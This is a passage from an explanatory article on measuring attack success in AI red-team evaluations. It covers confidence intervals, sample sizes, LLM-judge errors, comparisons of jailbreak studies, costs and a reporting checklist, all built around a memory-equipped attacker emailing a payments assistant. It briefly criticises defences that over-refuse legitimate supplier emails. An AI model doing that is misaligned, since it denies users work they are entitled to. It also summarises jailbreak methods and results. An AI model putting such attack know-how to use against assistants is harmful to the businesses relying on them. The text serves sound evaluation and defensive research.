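The usual 95% interval for a success rate p measured over n campaigns is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the memoryless attacker never beats the stateful assistant, p is zero and the interval has no width, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the intervals are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In its simulations with 100 test items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

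For zero successes, Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give an exact upper limit. It is the success rate at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 84 failed campaigns, the limit is 3.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of campaigns gives nearly the same answer. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 campaigns without a success. Dividing 3 by the 1,680 emails in the arm gives 0.18%, but that is a limit on the success rate per email, not per campaign.

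For general use, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, which works in small samples and when there are no successes. For 0 successes out of 84, it runs from 0% to 4.4%. Its upper end is slightly higher than the exact limit because the interval allows for error in both directions. For the memoryless attacker's 17 successes out of 84 against the fresh assistant, it runs from 13% to 30%.

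The sample size depends on the smallest difference that matters. Suppose the true success rates are 40% with memory and 20% without. If the company wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.4 − 0.2)² = 79

campaigns per arm. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, known as the test's *power*. A slightly more cautious calculation in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from a research unit in Cambridge, gives 83. The same table gives 33 for telling 40% from 10%, but 358 for telling 40% from 30%. With 36 campaigns per arm, the number in the history control by Jain and colleagues, a test would miss a difference between 20% and 40% more than half the time.

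The gap of 23 percentage points in the invented results has a 95% interval of about 9 to 38 points. Memory clearly helped this attacker, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Testing whether a stateful defender reduces the benefit of memory takes more campaigns because it requires comparing two differences in success rate. If memory raises success from 20% to 40% against the fresh assistant but leaves it at 20% against the stateful one, the company needs about 140 campaigns per arm. It should choose its main comparison before the test, since four arms allow six pairwise comparisons and one may look significant by chance.

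### Scoring errors over many attempts

The payments database shows fairly reliably whether the attack worked, but many other goals leave no such record. For example, if the attacker wanted to learn what other suppliers charge, the assistant could reveal those prices in many different words, so the evaluator would probably use a language model as the judge.

A judge that is nearly always right about single replies can still be unreliable about whole campaigns, because each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the basic retry formula implies that it will flag at least one reply in 18% of failed campaigns of 20 attempts and in 63% of those with 100. A true success rate of 20% within 20 attempts would then be measured as 35%, even if the judge never missed a real success.

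Real errors are rarely independent. If only a certain kind of reply misleads a judge, its false alarms will be concentrated in fewer campaigns. But an attacker that sees the verdicts can learn to produce such replies, which could make the problem much worse.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. In a study released in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks against three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests, and scored the answers in three ways. An attack that translates requests into less common languages ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. For one target, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English.

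When the same study repeated unchanged requests to Llama 2, the refusal-phrase check counted a success on every request, a trained classifier on 80%, and the language-model judge on half. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated that about 42% of the requests had succeeded. This is one person's informal estimate, but it suggests that the phrase check and the classifier were far too lenient.

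*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used many more human labels. People examined 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases (22%). (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are consistent with its other results.) On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. Because one judge had already flagged all of these answers, the result applies to difficult cases and not to everything a judge would see.

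Attacks that make many attempts gained most from these errors. On one model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people confirmed. That correction is rough because a request with several flags has several chances of including a real success, so the paper also recommends collecting more than one flagged answer per request. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, it takes 13 flags to be 95% sure that at least one is real.

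Adding more judges is a weaker remedy, since judges often made the same mistakes and sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer. But some judges are much better. When people checked the judges used by Talokar and colleagues, they found that 98–99% of the judges' positive verdicts were right and that the judges had caught 93–94% of real cases. An evaluator therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy on the actual test.

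A judge that runs during the test also affects what happens next. If it wrongly reports a success after the fourth email, the campaign stops, and nobody learns whether a later email would have worked. If it misses a real success and the attacker receives that verdict, the attacker may abandon an approach that works. Rescoring the saved emails cannot show how the campaign would have continued after a correct verdict.

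Thirteen of the 945 main campaigns by Jain and colleagues ended early in this way, on events that did not meet the final definition of success. The overall success rate is between 11.43% and 12.80%, depending on how many of the thirteen would have succeeded later. A survival curve should show campaigns that stop early like this as unfinished, not as failures.

In the email test, each campaign could run to its cap without the live check reporting success to the attacker. A separate judge could then find the first real success. This takes more compute, but it keeps one judge's mistakes from determining the whole result.

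### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and the measurements must be accurate enough to reflect those quantities. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one drug and three-year survival for another.

Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the first condition can matter. An attack that rewrites requests had a 64% success rate with five parallel searches and up to 25 answers per request, while an attack based on fictional stories had a 32% rate with a single answer. When the team allowed both at most five answers, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, and the team did not repeat the runs, so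 the budget may explain only part of the reversal.

A fair comparison should also include the plain request, repeated as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 a set of unmodified requests 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts. The two studies did not use identical judges, but the jailbreak may have added very little to what repetition alone could achieve.

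The choice of requests can make a measurement invalid. Some of the "harmful" requests in that earlier study asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten requests in the study's political activity category had an answer that would clearly break the AI company's rules. A high success rate on such a list does not show that a model is unsafe.

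Even with the same judge and the same requests, two systems can get different scores for the same level of security. If a judge flags a share s of real successes and a share f of failures, then

Reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. The reported failure rates are 60% and 46%. This would happen if, for example, the judge flagged 90% of the first system's failures (s) and 30% of its other answers (f), but 76% and 16% for the second system.

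Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

True rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For the first system, this is (60% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 50%. People have to label a sample of cases to estimate s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that the interval for the corrected rate should include the uncertainty from both that sample and the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one pair of error rates applies to every model. The correction becomes unstable when s is close to f.

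In the email test, people should label whole campaigns, including some from each arm and some that the judge did not flag. An attacker with memory may write in a different style by its fifteenth email, and the judge may make different mistakes on the replies.

### Cost and repeatability

Jain and colleagues did not log their token use, so they estimated it from the length of the saved text. Their 945 campaigns contained 13,189 attempts and used about 110 million tokens, or 8,300 per attempt. At that rate, the email test would use at most 56 million tokens. It would take about 53 hours if the campaigns ran one after another.

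Arms with the same number of attempts do not cost the same to run. An attacker with memory normally rereads its history before every email, so over a campaign of 20 emails it rereads 190 earlier exchanges, counting repeats, while a memoryless attacker rereads none. The report should therefore state how many tokens each arm used. If memory doubles the cost of an attempt, an attacker with a fixed budget might do better with twice as many memoryless attempts.

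A test repeated later may give a different result, because companies update and withdraw their models. In the benchmark's conference scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11 of 20 campaigns in one set of tests and 47 of 60 in another. This difference is near the limit of what chance would produce. The saved transcripts are not enough to confirm which revision of each model was used, so one of the models may have changed between the two sets.

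Recording model names, dates and settings helps, but one name may refer to several revisions of a model. Adding an open-weight model as a second defender is a stronger safeguard, since its files can stay the same for years. If attack success in a later test changes against the commercial model but not against the open-weight one, the attacker and the scoring are probably not the cause.

### Ordinary users who retry

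A defence that refuses every email about bank details would get a perfect score on the attack test but be useless to the company. The evaluator therefore also needs emails from genuine suppliers, including some who really have changed banks. The assistant should handle these emails correctly, perhaps by asking a colleague to confirm the change by phone.

Genuine suppliers also retry by sending reminders, correcting mistakes and rephrasing questions, and a stateful assistant may mistake the third reminder for an attack. The evaluation should therefore send genuine suppliers' emails, including realistic follow-ups, to both the fresh and the stateful assistant.

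Allowing retries can hide how much a defence inconveniences users. In the competition by Jain and colleagues, the median team's defence gave a helpful answer on 96.6% of ordinary topics at the first attempt and on 99.1% within three. One team's defence rose from 70.8% to 89.6%, so reporting only the second figure would hide that more than a quarter of topics needed a retry or never got a helpful answer. Each retry also used a newly written question, so the results do not show whether repeating the same question would have worked.

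### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| What counts as a success, and whether the rate is by attempt or by campaign | Comparing 5% of emails with 50% of campaigns |
| The retry budget, its unit and any practice beforehand | Crediting an attack's design with gains that came from extra attempts |
| The attacker's feedback and memory, with results for a memoryless attacker on the same budget | Mistaking the effect of retrying for the effect of memory |
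| What the defender keeps, and when each side's records are erased | Applying a result for a fresh assistant to one that remembers |
| Success after each attempt, with the number of campaigns still running | Hiding a curve that is still rising, or one that rests on a few campaigns |
| Why each campaign ended | Counting a crash as a successful attack |
| The number of campaigns and situations, with an interval even for zero successes | Reading 0 out of 84 as proof of security |
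| The judge's error rates over whole campaigns, for each arm | Counting the judge's false alarms as successes |
| Model versions, dates, settings and tokens used | Crediting a new defence with the effect of a model update |
| Ordinary users' success at the first try and after retries | Overlooking a defence that often refuses legitimate requests |
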